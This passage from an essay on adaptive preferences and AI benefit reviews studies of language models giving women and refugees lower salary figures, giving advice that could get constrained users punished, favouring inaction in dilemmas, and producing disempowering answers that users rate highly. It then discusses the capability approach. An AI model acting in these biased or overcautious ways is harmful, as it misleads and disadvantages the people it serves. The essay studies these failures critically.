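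Low aspirations also seem to affect people's later lives. What Works Wellbeing's *All I have to do is dream* describes research on an earlier British cohort, born in 1958, in which teenagers' aspirations predicted their later education and jobs, even after accounting for ability and financial barriers. The research also found that high aspirations can lead to disappointment, so encouraging a girl to aim higher does more for her if someone also helps her achieve her goals.

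In development studies, David Clark's review of the evidence that poor people suppress their wants and hopes, *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being* (2009), found "only limited support for the adaptation argument" in evidence that was often hard to interpret. The 2007 working paper behind it adds that adaptation is not universal and, where it occurs, seems much less damaging than philosophers suppose. This does not contradict Burchardt, who found a difference between groups but did not claim that most poor people have given up. It does mean that someone's poverty alone is little reason to assume that her wants have shrunk.

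### Freelancers in Nairobi

People's answers can look like adaptation when they are actually comparisons. Latif (2026), in *Decent Work Standards and Non-Conventional Work*, surveyed 52 Kenyans who find freelance work through online platforms, and interviewed 20 of them. Four in five have a degree, so they are not among Kenya's poorest, but they have few good jobs to choose from. On scales from 0 to 4, they rated their work an average of 3.1 for safety and well-being, 3.1 for inclusion and 2.9 for work-life satisfaction, but only 1.3 for consistent income and 1.1 for protection by the platforms' policies. They averaged 39 paid hours a week and another 20 unpaid, looking for jobs and writing proposals.

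Latif suggests that the good scores may reflect both real improvements in people's lives and adaptation to limited alternatives. The interviews mostly support the first explanation. One woman, Clara, prefers platform work because an office job would pay her 40,000 shillings a month for ten-hour days, when her rent alone was 25,000. People resigned to their situation would also be unlikely to give such low marks for income and protection. Baber would say that the workers have chosen their best option and would gladly take a better one.

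The score for inclusion is more misleading. Several freelancers said foreign clients distrust Kenyans, and one was sure he would see better jobs if he changed the location on his profile to the United States. Some avoid clients who seem likely to be prejudiced. This makes their working days more pleasant and their answers about discrimination more positive, but the survey doesn't record the jobs they didn't apply for.

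The workers' lack of interest in unions is the best candidate for an adaptive preference. One man said that collective action was "something that I am not looking for". He may have stopped wanting what he thought he couldn't get, or he may have judged that organising wouldn't help him. He competes with strangers all over the world, and Latif notes that workers may see stronger protections as a risk if these attract better-resourced competitors. We can't determine which explanation is right from one round of interviews, or how common either attitude is from 52 volunteers, mostly from around Nairobi.

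### Signals an AI system could misread

The best-supported form of adaptation is lower aspirations among people who grew up with few options, particularly since, in the experiment with women council leaders, girls' hopes rose when an option opened up. Older Indians clearly have a great deal of illness they do not know about, though much of it has probably never been diagnosed. There is little sign that adults who become poor get used to it. The surveys do not settle whether satisfaction adapts in people who have been deprived all their lives.

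An AI system is therefore most likely to go wrong when it takes a person's goals as a measure of what would benefit her. If its developers judge it by how often users achieve their goals, it will appear to do more for the girl who wanted to work in a shop than for the one who wanted to be a doctor. Judging it this way would also reward it for favouring modest goals, because they are easier to reach.

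The fact that people don't report an illness is also poor evidence that they don't have it. A man in Rajasthan who doesn't know he has high blood pressure won't ask a health assistant about it, and if the assistant asks him, he will say he doesn't have it. Suppose a system divides 100 screening clinics between Kerala and Rajasthan, treating their populations as equal. If it uses reported illness, it sends 92 to Kerala and 8 to Rajasthan. If it uses test results, it sends 41 to Kerala and 59 to Rajasthan. Whether people in Rajasthan have adapted or have never seen a doctor doesn't change this allocation, but it does affect the remedy. A blood pressure cuff is enough for people who have never seen a doctor, whereas someone who thinks breathlessness is normal may also need to hear that it isn't.

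High ratings are ambiguous in the same way as the Kenyan scores. A woman with no doctor nearby may give a medical chatbot five stars because her only alternative is nothing, and she would be right to prefer the chatbot. Her rating is weak evidence of whether the advice was good enough, and developers who compared it with the rating of a woman who has a doctor would be comparing ratings made against different baselines.

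Complaints deserve more trust. The Germans who had been poor for four years still reported that their lives were worse, so an AI system is probably wrong if it treats a poor user's persistent dissatisfaction as a passing mood or expects her to get over it.

Developers might try to correct for adaptation by adjusting for a user's background. According to LibreTexts, researchers can use class, caste or gender to look for adapted aspirations in large datasets, but can't always remove their effect from the data. Correcting for adaptation in one person is harder still. Burchardt's results make it more likely that a girl from a poor family who wants to work in a shop has lowered her aspirations, but plenty of girls from rich families want to do the same, and she may simply be someone who would like the work.

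## Tests and records of AI systems

Suppose an AI model tells a girl from a poor family to take the shop job. One possible cause is adapted preferences in the data, if its developers trained it on the choices and ratings of people who had stopped hoping for anything better. The model may also have picked up a stereotype from its training text, where girls like her mostly work in shops. The developers may have used a poor proxy for benefit, such as how often users reach their goals. Or the model may lean towards inaction and tell everyone to leave things as they are.

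The same advice would need a different remedy in each case. Recruiting hopeful raters won't remove a stereotype, and a model without stereotypes can still have a bad target. Most evidence from real systems so far points to causes other than adapted preferences.

### Salary advice

A model's advice can change when the prompt says who is asking. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues asked four models what salary a job applicant should request as an opening offer. The applicant wanted a junior or senior post in one of five fields in Denver in 2024. Some versions of the question also gave the applicant's sex or ethnicity, or described the applicant as an expatriate, migrant or refugee. The researchers put each version to each model 30 times.

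The models often suggested lower figures for women than for men, and mostly suggested lower ones for refugees. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 showed a statistically significant difference, whereas chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers then combined the characteristics with the highest averages into one profile and those with the lowest into another. The first, a male Asian expatriate, got significantly higher figures than the second, a female Hispanic refugee, in 35 of 40 comparisons. The gap between most pairs of users would be smaller, since these two profiles are the extremes.

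A developer could easily have missed this, because when the researchers told the same models to answer exam questions as personas such as a woman or a refugee, only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference.

A bias towards inaction can't explain the salary figures, because every answer was a number and none amounted to doing nothing. Stereotypes are a likely cause, since the models learned from text about a world where women and refugees tend to earn less. But some of that text may come from women who asked for less because they expected less, in which case the models also learned from adapted expectations. Researchers could test this by asking a model what such applicants usually request and, separately, what employers usually pay them. If the model's advice was closer to the requests than to the pay, adapted expectations would be the better explanation.

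Either way, a model may also be basing its advice on what refugees typically earn, which may be a fair forecast of what an employer will offer a refugee but is a poor guide to what she should ask for. An earlier test, *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024), found that GPT-4o's figures differed by a median of $23,000 depending on whether an employee or an employer was asking. This suggests that the model was adjusting its figure to suit the asker's side as well as estimating the going rate.

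If a woman asks for a starting salary of $90,000 where a man asks for $100,000, and both get what they ask for and then a 3% raise every year, she will have earned about $115,000 less after ten years. By then she may think of her salary as normal for someone like her.

The four models date from around 2024, and newer ones may do better. But a user's sex or migration status can now matter even if the user doesn't mention it in the current conversation. As Sorokovikova and colleagues point out, an assistant with memory may already have that information from earlier conversations.

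### Advice for people who are not free to act

An assistant that ignored people's circumstances altogether would also give bad advice. A woman may have the right to leave her employer but be unable to because her visa depends on him. In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice such obstacles when users don't mention them. They drew on reports by the United Nations and human rights groups to write 400 messages in the voices of people who can't use the rights they have on paper. One is from an Afghan girl who watches her twin brother leave for school each morning. She doesn't explain that girls over twelve aren't allowed to attend secondary school, because everyone around her knows it.

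People who knew the regions checked 200 of the messages and worked out the writer's situation correctly in 189. An AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then scored the answers of 15 models from 1 to 5. It agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of answers. The table gives the average scores of six models, with higher scores for safer advice:

| Model | Understands the situation | User can act on the advice | Tone | Physical safety | Social safety |
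|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 4.76 | 3.48 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.18 | 3.63 | 4.21 | 3.08 | 2.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 4.34 | 2.99 | 2.73 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.03 | 3.11 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 3.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.72 | 2.75 | 3.71 | 2.73 | 2.45 |
| Llama | 2.59 | 1.62 | 2.49 | 2.40 | 1.74 |

All 15 models scored lower on giving advice the user could act on than on understanding her situation, by 24% on average. The judge may have applied one scale more strictly than the other, so the size of this gap is hard to interpret, but the differences between models are more informative. The gap was 37% for Llama and 5% for GPT-6.1-Sol, so stronger models seem to be getting better at turning what they notice into advice people can use.

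Safety has improved much less. GPT-6.1-Sol's advice was far easier to act on than Kimi K2.6's, but the two models' average safety scores were almost the same. GPT-6.1-Sol did worse on social safety, meaning its advice was more likely to get users punished by their families, employers or neighbours.

Some models answered as if the user were free to negotiate. They advised a North Korean teenager who had found a suspicious device to contact the local authorities. They advised a Pakistani child in hereditary debt bondage at a brick kiln to communicate clearly with his father and practise mindfulness, which might help him adapt to the kiln but would not get him out of it.

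Adapted preferences are unlikely to be the main cause of these errors, because the models tend to assume that people have more options than they do. Nor does a lean towards inaction explain why models send people to the police. Iranmanesh and colleagues blame the training text, which comes disproportionately from people who are free to act. That amounts to a stereotype about users in general. A poor proxy may make it worse, since raters who have never lived under such constraints can tell whether an answer sounds caring more easily than whether it would work. The study didn't test this, but it did find the widest gaps between tone and safety in the best models. (Part of that is arithmetic, because safety scores vary much less between models than tone scores do.)

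Advice that a person can follow may still leave her situation unchanged. If a model told the Afghan girl to help her mother and make the best of things, she could do that fairly safely. The benchmark measures whether people can act on advice, but not whether the advice would give them more options. Developers who trained a model only for feasibility and safety might therefore get one that helps people put up with their constraints. A better answer might tell the girl about lessons she could follow at home and help her judge the risks.

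### A preference for inaction

Models can also be too reluctant to recommend change. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models' answers to moral dilemmas with people's. The researchers first gave 13 dilemmas to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The models chose inaction more often than the Americans did, even when acting might have helped more people. The models did so again in reworded dilemmas and in everyday ones from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

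The models also tended to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when rewording the question changed which answer meant acting. A preprint of the research, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o was an exception.

Researchers can detect a preference for inaction by presenting the same choice in two ways. For example, they could ask a model whether the council should open Meera's school, then describe the council as about to open it and ask whether the council should stop. A model with a consistent view about the school will answer yes to one question and no to the other. A model that answers no to both favours whatever will happen if nobody acts.

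Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) put 218 such pairs to eight models in *OMIT the Action*. Gemma 3 12B answered no both times in 55% of pairs, GPT-4o mini in 45%, Llama 3.1 70B in 11% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 6%. In all three model families where they compared a smaller and a larger model, the larger one did this less often. But a low rate doesn't guarantee consistency, since Gemini 2.0 Flash answered yes both times in 23% of pairs.

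These figures probably overstate how common the problem is. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which AI personas with different moral theories disagreed. On average, the models answered no both times in about 30% of these dilemmas, compared with about 17% in a random sample that also included the other dilemmas. Because "no" always meant inaction, the test also can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a habit of saying no.

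The prompt also affects how often models answer "no" both times. The models Lee and colleagues tested did this less often when told to state a moral principle before answering. They did it more often when told to argue against their own first answer, perhaps because a first answer of "no" is hard to change.

Answering no twice isn't always a mistake, since many people think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. That view is reasonable when applied to a surgeon or a soldier, but it is a weaker reason for telling Meera not to enrol, because she would be changing her own life.

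A model that leans towards inaction can hurt disadvantaged people more, even if it treats everyone alike and uses no stereotypes. Suppose a model wrongly advises against 30% of the changes that would help people. If a change would help 60 out of every 100 poor users but only 20 out of every 100 rich ones, the model will wrongly advise 18 of the poor users and 6 of the rich ones against it.

The last of the four studies by Cheung and colleagues looked for the cause of the biases. The chat version of Llama 3.1 had both. The version that had only been through initial training on text had neither, and nor did a version that developers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that the biases came from training the model to behave like a good chatbot. Developers often use people's ratings to judge how well a chatbot behaves, and the lean towards inaction may have arisen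 because those ratings are a poor proxy for good behaviour. The raters may also have had adapted preferences, but these would not easily explain why the models were more reluctant to act than people were.

### A health algorithm that measured spending

Much simpler systems have favoured people who already had more. American health systems use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital.

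The algorithm used a patient's age, sex, insurance, diagnoses, treatments and spending in one year to predict the cost of her care the next year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the difference disappeared would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

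To see how the error arises, imagine that Ann and Beth each need $10,000 of care a year. Ann gets all of it. Beth can't take time off work for appointments and gets only $7,000 worth. The algorithm correctly predicts that they will cost $10,000 and $7,000 again next year. The programme accepts patients with predicted costs above $9,000, so Ann gets a nurse to coordinate her care and Beth does not. Beth keeps missing appointments, and her low spending makes the prediction look right.

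The direct cause here is clearly a poor proxy, because the developers predicted spending when the hospital wanted to find need. The reasons Black patients received less care are harder to separate. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest problems with transport, work and childcare, discrimination by doctors, and patients' distrust of the health system. Some patients may have stopped wanting care they expected to be bad, which would be adaptation, while others wanted care and couldn't get it. Spending doesn't distinguish the two groups, and treating low spending as low need is much like inferring from Meera's days at home that she prefers housework.

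Doctors made the final decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%.

Changing what the algorithm predicted made much more difference. The researchers trained new versions on the same kind of data. In the version that predicted total cost, 14% of the patients ranked in the top 3% were Black, compared with 27% in the version that predicted how many chronic illnesses would flare up. The manufacturer then confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, and a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%. When the paper appeared, the researchers and the manufacturer were working on an improved version for general use.

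This improvement did not require finding out what patients wanted. But counting recorded illnesses misses people such as the many Indians whose high blood pressure no doctor had diagnosed.

### What users approve of

Developers of language models often use approval as a proxy for benefit. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined whether approval and benefit differ in real conversations with Claude, a model made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. They used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations from December 2025 for ones that might leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the model's, or lead them to act against their own values.

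Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any of these kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it.

The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users approved more often than average of conversations with moderate or severe risks, and of conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values, but the classifier often recognised such cases by the user's regret, so we would expect low ratings.

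Approval therefore seems least reliable when people don't realise that something has gone wrong. But the evidence is indirect, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a better one. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

A model trained on people's judgements need not fully reproduce users' apparent preference for disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, then chose among them using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This made little difference to the share of disempowering answers, so the reward model did not reproduce users' apparent preference for them, but it did little to discourage them either.

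A poor proxy is the best explanation for these findings. Adapted preferences may contribute, since some people may come to prefer a chatbot's company because they have no one else. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed heavy reliance on Claude, users had no other support or had rejected it. The study did not compare users by sex or income, so we can't tell from it whether stereotypes played a part. A bias towards inaction probably doesn't explain the findings, since the model writes break-up messages for people.

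The definition of disempowerment also limits what the study can show about deprivation. Sharma and colleagues count a person as empowered if she understands her situation and acts on her own values, however few options she has. A prisoner can be empowered in this sense, and so can Meera if she knows about the school, values housework and stays at home.

Conversely, the classifier might flag a conversation in which Claude called a woman's husband abusive and told her to leave him. A model given only one side of a quarrel will often misjudge it. But for Vasanti, who thought beatings were part of a woman's lot, the same advice might have been the most useful thing anyone had told her. The researchers accept that safety should come first in a crisis, but Vasanti might not have described her marriage as one. An assistant that only helped her clarify her own values might have left her in that marriage.

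### From preferences to later options

None of these studies traces the whole process of entrenchment, in which a deployed system relies on adapted preferences and so limits people's later options. The controlled tests score advice that nobody acted on. The hospital records show who got extra care, but not whether those who missed out had fewer options years later. Conversations with Claude rarely show what the user did next. None of the studies establishes that the preferences in the data had adapted.

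A study that did all this would have to begin before people's options changed. Suppose a government plans to open secondary schools for girls in several hundred towns and draws lots to decide the order. Researchers ask girls and their parents what they want before and after their school opens. They train two versions of an assistant, one on ratings from towns still waiting and the other on ratings from towns that have had a school for two years. As each remaining town gets its school, they randomly assign the town one of the two versions. Both versions tell every girl about the school, since hiding it would be wrong.

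For the next five years, the researchers record who enrols, who stays, and what work the girls can get. They also record whether councils add places or close schools for lack of demand. They should assign assistants to whole towns because, if an assistant discourages enough girls from enrolling, the school may close, and girls who never used the assistant will lose the option too.

If girls had fewer options in towns where the assistant had learned from the waiting towns, its training ratings would be to blame. The surveys could help to show whether people in those towns had adapted or just knew little about school. To find out how much the other causes matter, researchers could change one thing at a time:

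| Possible cause | What researchers would change |
|---|---|
| Adapted preferences | Whose ratings they use to train the assistant |
| Stereotypes | Whether the assistant has information about the user's sex and background |
| Poor proxy | Whether they reward approval or how users are doing a year later |
| Lean towards inaction | Whether a girl is enrolled unless she objects, or at home unless she applies |

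The study would have to be large. If 25% of girls enrolled with one assistant and 20% with the other, researchers would need about 1,100 girls in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need several times as many if they assigned whole towns to one assistant or the other, because girls in the same town tend to make similar choices.

Developers could do part of this work much sooner by training the two versions, asking both the same questions about school, and comparing the answers before any girl used either version. If the answers were the same, adapted ratings would probably not be affecting the assistant's advice, and there would be little reason to spend five years following the girls.

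## Capability thresholds as a baseline for AI benefit

If developers found that an assistant's advice depended on whose ratings it had learned from, they could look for other raters. They could also stop defining benefit by ratings and define it by what each girl is able to do as a result of the advice. The capability approach, which Sen began and Nussbaum turned into a theory of basic entitlements, is the most fully developed way to do this.

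### What people can do with what they have

In Sen's terms, functionings are what a person does or is, such as reading or being well nourished, and capabilities are her real freedom to achieve them, whether or not she uses it. Someone who is fasting and someone in a famine both go without food, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Similarly, Meera spends her days on housework whether the school is open or shut, but her capabilities differ between the two cases.

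People with the same resources may have very different capabilities, because what they can do with a resource depends on their personal characteristics and social conditions, called conversion factors. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, point out that a two-storey house is safe shelter only for someone who can manage the stairs. If somebody gives Meera a phone with an AI tutor, she may still learn little because she can't read, her brother keeps the phone, or the neighbours disapprove of a grown woman taking lessons.

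Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities:

| Capability | What a person should be able to do or be |
|---|---|
| Life | Live to a normal age |
| Bodily health | Be healthy, well fed and adequately housed |
| Bodily integrity | Move about freely, be safe from violence, and make her own choices about sex and having children |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Think, imagine and create, with the education this takes |
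| Emotions | Love, grieve and feel anger without fear stunting her feelings |
| Practical reason | Form her own idea of a good life and plan for it |
| Affiliation | Live with others as an equal, free from humiliation |
| Other species | Live with concern for animals, plants and nature |
| Play | Laugh and enjoy leisure |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, own property and seek work on equal terms |

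Governments should bring everyone up to a threshold on each of these capabilities, and having plenty of one can't make up for too little of another. A town that keeps Meera illiterate can't compensate her with more time to play.

Sen declined to fix a list of capabilities. He thought the right list depends on its purpose. An official comparing famine relief schemes, for example, has to look at nutrition and can probably ignore play. Sen also doubted that anyone could settle in advance how much weight each capability should get. And he wanted people to decide together which capabilities matter, and they would have less reason to do so if a theorist had already decided for them.

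### A model of benefit

London and Heidari turned the approach into a formal model of how AI systems can benefit or wrong people. They mean it as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers and don't currently intend anyone to program it into a machine.

A person chooses resources x from those she can get, and a way f of using them. Given her characteristics c and her society s, these choices produce a set of functionings b = f(x; s, c), or one way of living. Her freedom, Q, is the set of all the b she could reach. AI systems and information both count as resources.

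Two different scales apply to each option b. The function r(b) scores it on the basic capabilities, and θ is the minimum score on each. The options that meet every minimum make up a smaller set:

Q* = all b in Q for which r(b) ≥ θ on every capability.

London and Heidari call Q* a person's real freedom, and hold that everyone is entitled to have at least one option in it.

The other scale, v(b), measures how well an option serves the person's own goals. It reflects her informed and considered values, not the everyday preferences u that might lead her to send an angry message when drunk. It can have several dimensions, such as career and family, so one option may be neither better nor worse than another. Her best available life plans, written M(Q, v), are the options in Q that no other option in Q beats on v.

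An interaction with an AI system, or with another person, changes Q to Q′. It is permissible only if it meets two conditions. Under the threshold condition, someone who had an option in Q* must still have one afterwards. Under the life-plan condition, she must also still be able to live at least as well by her own values:

for every b in M(Q, v), there is some b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b).

A permissible interaction can be weakly or meaningfully beneficial. A smart speaker that saves its owner from having to find her phone to play music is a weak benefit if it improves her options only by u. A meaningful benefit improves a person's real freedom or best life plans. London and Heidari's examples include AI that plans routes for relief supplies after a disaster, and AI that lets a small business owner build web pages when she can't afford custom software.

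They also say when someone may overrule a person for her own good. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Alan Goldman, a man who wants to go uptown is so absorbed in conversation that he steps onto a downtown train, and his friend drags him off. The friend knows where the man wants to go, knows he has made a mistake, has no time to tell him, and does him little harm. All four conditions are necessary to justify overruling someone. An assistant that secretly enrolled Meera would not meet them even if she had misunderstood what the school offers, because it could tell her.

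### Meera's options in the model

Suppose housework, the stall and study differ on only two of the ten capabilities, and that the threshold is 5 on each. The capability scores below are invented, and Meera's two sets of ratings stand in for v:

| Option | Thought | Control over her environment | First ratings | Second ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housework | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Market stall | 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
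| Study | 7 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

Before the ban, she can choose study or housework. Only study meets both thresholds, so the ban empties Q* and violates the threshold condition. This would be true even if she had rated study 4 from the start. A system that advised the council to close a reopened school because no girls wanted to attend would also violate the condition. A preference-based system could easily give that advice, so this is an advantage of the threshold.

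Even after the school opens, Meera may stay at home if her preferences have adapted. Her best life plan, housework, then falls below the threshold, but London and Heidari distinguish people who choose such a life from people who have no alternative. If an assistant removed the option of housework to get her into school, it would violate the life-plan condition, because she values housework at 6 and study at only 4.

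### Starting below the threshold

The model is less suited to the nine years in between, because the threshold condition applies only to people who start with an option in Q*, and Meera has none during the ban. According to a footnote, nobody should further impede such a person's access to basic capabilities, but no formula covers this.

The formula for improving real freedom has a similar gap. It requires that for every old option in Q* there is a new one at least as good, and that some new option is better than some old one. If Q* was empty, no new option can be better than an old one, so the formula can't count opening the school as an improvement. Yet London and Heidari write that the most significant benefits are those that lift people above a threshold they could not reach before. All such people start with an empty Q*, so the formula leaves out the benefits London and Heidari consider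 most significant.

The life-plan formula doesn't make up for this. Meera's second ratings put study below housework, so opening the school doesn't improve her best life plan either. Taken literally, the model gives the same answer as the assistant that worked from her adapted preferences.

The weak-benefit formula also counts too many changes as benefits, because an option available after the change only has to beat one available before it, even one that was already inferior. Suppose Meera has her first ratings and all three options, and somebody takes away the stall. Study still beats housework, so losing the stall qualifies as a weak benefit. London and Heidari's own explanation rules this out, since they say an improvement must either add an option or replace one with something better.

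Capping scores at the threshold and comparing all of a person's options, including those outside Q*, would close these gaps for basic capabilities. With the cap, study scores 5 and 5, the stall 3 and 5, and housework 2 and 3. For every option she had before the change, she must still have one that scores at least as high on each capability. The change benefits her if she also gains an option that none of her old ones matched on every capability.

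For someone who starts above the threshold, the rule against losses is equivalent to the original threshold condition, because any option that meets every threshold gets full marks. For someone who starts below, it forbids making things worse, as the footnote asks. It also recognises partial progress. The stall doesn't bring Meera up to the threshold on thought, but it does give her more control over her life than housework did. The table shows which changes count as meaningful benefits during the ban:

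| Change | By life plans, first ratings | By life plans, second ratings | By real freedom, as written | By real freedom, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A charity sets her up with the stall | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The council opens the school | Yes | No | No | Yes |

In the earlier example of 100 girls, a system that added up their current ratings would no longer reopen the school after nine years, because too many had lost interest. Under the repaired rule, reopening it benefits all 100 girls in the ninth year just as in the first. But the council can't use the rule to decide whether the school is worth the resources or whether to spend them on a clinic instead. London and Heidari leave the question of whose claims come first to later work.

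### How the status quo returns

The thresholds don't depend on what Meera wants, but two other parts of the model let her circumstances back in.

London and Heidari allow the threshold θ to vary with a person's characteristics, because someone with a profound disability may be unable to reach the usual level of some capabilities. Those characteristics also include acquired skills such as reading. If the ban left Meera illiterate, a careless analyst could give her a lower threshold for thought and conclude that her life at home meets it. To prevent this, θ should vary only with limits that no available help could remove, and disabled people should have a say in what those limits are.

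Her values cause more trouble. London and Heidari require v to be informed and considered, but not that she formed it when she had a decent choice. If Meera has visited the school, thought about it carefully and still gives study a 4, that 4 is part of v. They also hold v fixed and leave changes in it to later work. The model therefore can't represent what happens when an assistant honestly persuades her that housework isn't so bad, or when a term at school restores her interest. (It does cover deception.)

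This matters most above the thresholds, where v measures benefit. If Meera had learned to read before the ban, housework might score 5 on both capabilities, and opening the school would benefit her only if she valued it. The strongest evidence of adaptation comes from Burchardt's British teenagers, who were in roughly this position. Guaranteeing basic schooling does not help a girl who already has it but has stopped hoping to be a doctor.

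Developers could treat gains and losses differently. They could use Meera's current values to protect the life she has, and require her consent before changing it. But they wouldn't treat a rating she formed while the school was shut as proof that opening it does her no good. To apply this rule, they would need to know which options people had lost and when, and to distinguish important missing options, such as schooling, from trivial ones, such as a new brand of soap.

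The life-plan condition also protects people who already have more than enough. Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, shows how one person's capability can cause someone else a loss. Sona paid $500 for a car that is worth $900 to Ravi. If she sells it to him for $600, he gains $300 and she gains $100. If Ravi instead gets a gun and takes the car by threatening her, he gains $900 and she loses $500.

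If those amounts are the values of the best outcomes each can secure, giving Ravi the gun breaks the life-plan condition, because Sona can no longer do as well as before. But once he has it, taking it away also breaks the condition, because his best outcome falls from $900 to $300. Whether the condition rules out arming him or disarming him would therefore depend only on whether he already has the gun.

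London and Heidari do say that a person's claim to pursue a life plan ends where it interferes with other people's basic entitlements. Their formula omits this limit. Adding it would resolve Ravi's case, but not the case of a landowner whose plan to breed racehorses harms nobody but whose taxes could pay for Meera's school. In cases like his, the life-plan condition should give way when that is necessary to bring someone else up to the threshold and still leaves him above it. Even then, he may have to give up too much, because if there are always more people below the threshold, he could eventually lose everything he has above it unless the rule also limits how much any one person must give up.

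An AI system that advises a finance ministry would face this problem every day, though an assistant that helps one user with her homework seldom will. If the advisory system followed the life-plan condition literally, it would reject almost any tax that made a rich person give up something he cared about.

### Paternalism, arbitrary lists and culture

Setting a threshold without regard to what people want can seem paternalistic. Nussbaum replies that people may decline what the state guarantees, except that children may have to attend school because their freedom as adults depends on it. So a government could require Meera to go at ten but not at thirty. Nussbaum also replies that a bill of rights is paternalistic only towards those who would deny others their rights. The ban was itself a decision about how girls should live, and opening the school overrules the authorities that made it,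 not the girls.

The reply works well for an open school, but less well when providing an option uses money that people would rather spend on something else. If every woman in a village wants a well and the government builds a school instead, making attendance optional does little for them.

Critics also ask why the list has ten capabilities, and why these ten. Nussbaum presents it as a revisable account of what a life worthy of human dignity requires, in terms that people of different religions could accept. She keeps it abstract so that each country can fill in the details and set its thresholds through its own political process. That makes the list easier to accept, but it means "education" could be three years of school or twelve. If the legislature that barred Meera also decides how much schooling a girl needs, it may set the threshold at whatever girls already get.

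A developer could try to do without a list of capabilities. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a measure of human power, inspired by Sen, that covers any goal a person might have. But an AI that gave no goal special importance would need some other reason to prioritize helping someone learn to read over helping them learn to juggle.

Critics who call Nussbaum's list of capabilities culturally biased say that a philosopher from Chicago has no business telling Indian villagers what matters. Nussbaum answers that cultures are not uniform and that people within them argue about what matters all the time. Vasanti is as Indian as the husband who beat her. Nussbaum also revised the list after discussions in India, giving more weight to bodily integrity and property. Under her approach, traditional ways of life can continue as long as people are able to leave them.

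But the option to leave can change life for those who stay. Where every woman lives in seclusion, people infer nothing about a woman from her seclusion. Once some women leave, those who remain have to explain why they stay, and some may regret that. This is a real loss, but it can hardly justify denying the option to women who want to leave.

An AI company that adopted Nussbaum's list for users around the world would have less authority than she expects a government to have. The company could reasonably use the list to decide what to check, such as whether its advice would leave someone unable to see a doctor. It would have less justification for setting thresholds that no public had debated.

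### When the deprived choose the list

Letting the affected people choose the list of capabilities is an obvious answer to the charge of bias, and it is close to what Sen wanted. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, in the chapter that LibreTexts reproduces, warns that adapted preferences can then influence the list. A group brought up to expect little may leave a capability off because its members think they could never have it. In the earlier example, most of the 100 girls have stopped wanting school after seven years of the ban, so from then on a majority vote would remove the standard meant to protect them from their adapted preferences.

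She also warns about people who decline an option they have. A woman may think that a school isn't really open to someone like her, or that it would be wrong for her to go. An observer who sees that the school is open and that she stays home may assume she chose freely and inquire no further. The capability approach treats adults by default as agents who run their own lives, which is usually right but makes this error easy to make.

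Robeyns looks to discussion as a remedy for adaptation. Under Khader's method, aid workers who suspect adaptation first work with the people concerned to find out how the preference affects their basic flourishing. If there is still good reason for concern, they look for a way forward together. Solava Ibrahim describes a similar process in development projects, in which people reflect critically on their lives, form hopes for something better and plan how to achieve it. Adaptation can hinder this process, but the discussion may also undo the adaptation.

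An AI assistant could do some of this with Meera. It could ask what she thinks would happen if she enrolled, and tell her if other women her age already attend. But it talks to her alone, and people may need to hear neighbours admit to the same wish before they take their own seriously. A better design might put her in touch with those women, if they were willing and it was safe.

In both cases, a fixed minimum gives some protection while people talk. The town's girls could debate what else belongs on the list but could not vote to remove the school, and Meera could take years to decide about the school while her place stayed open.

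### Measuring what AI does for capabilities

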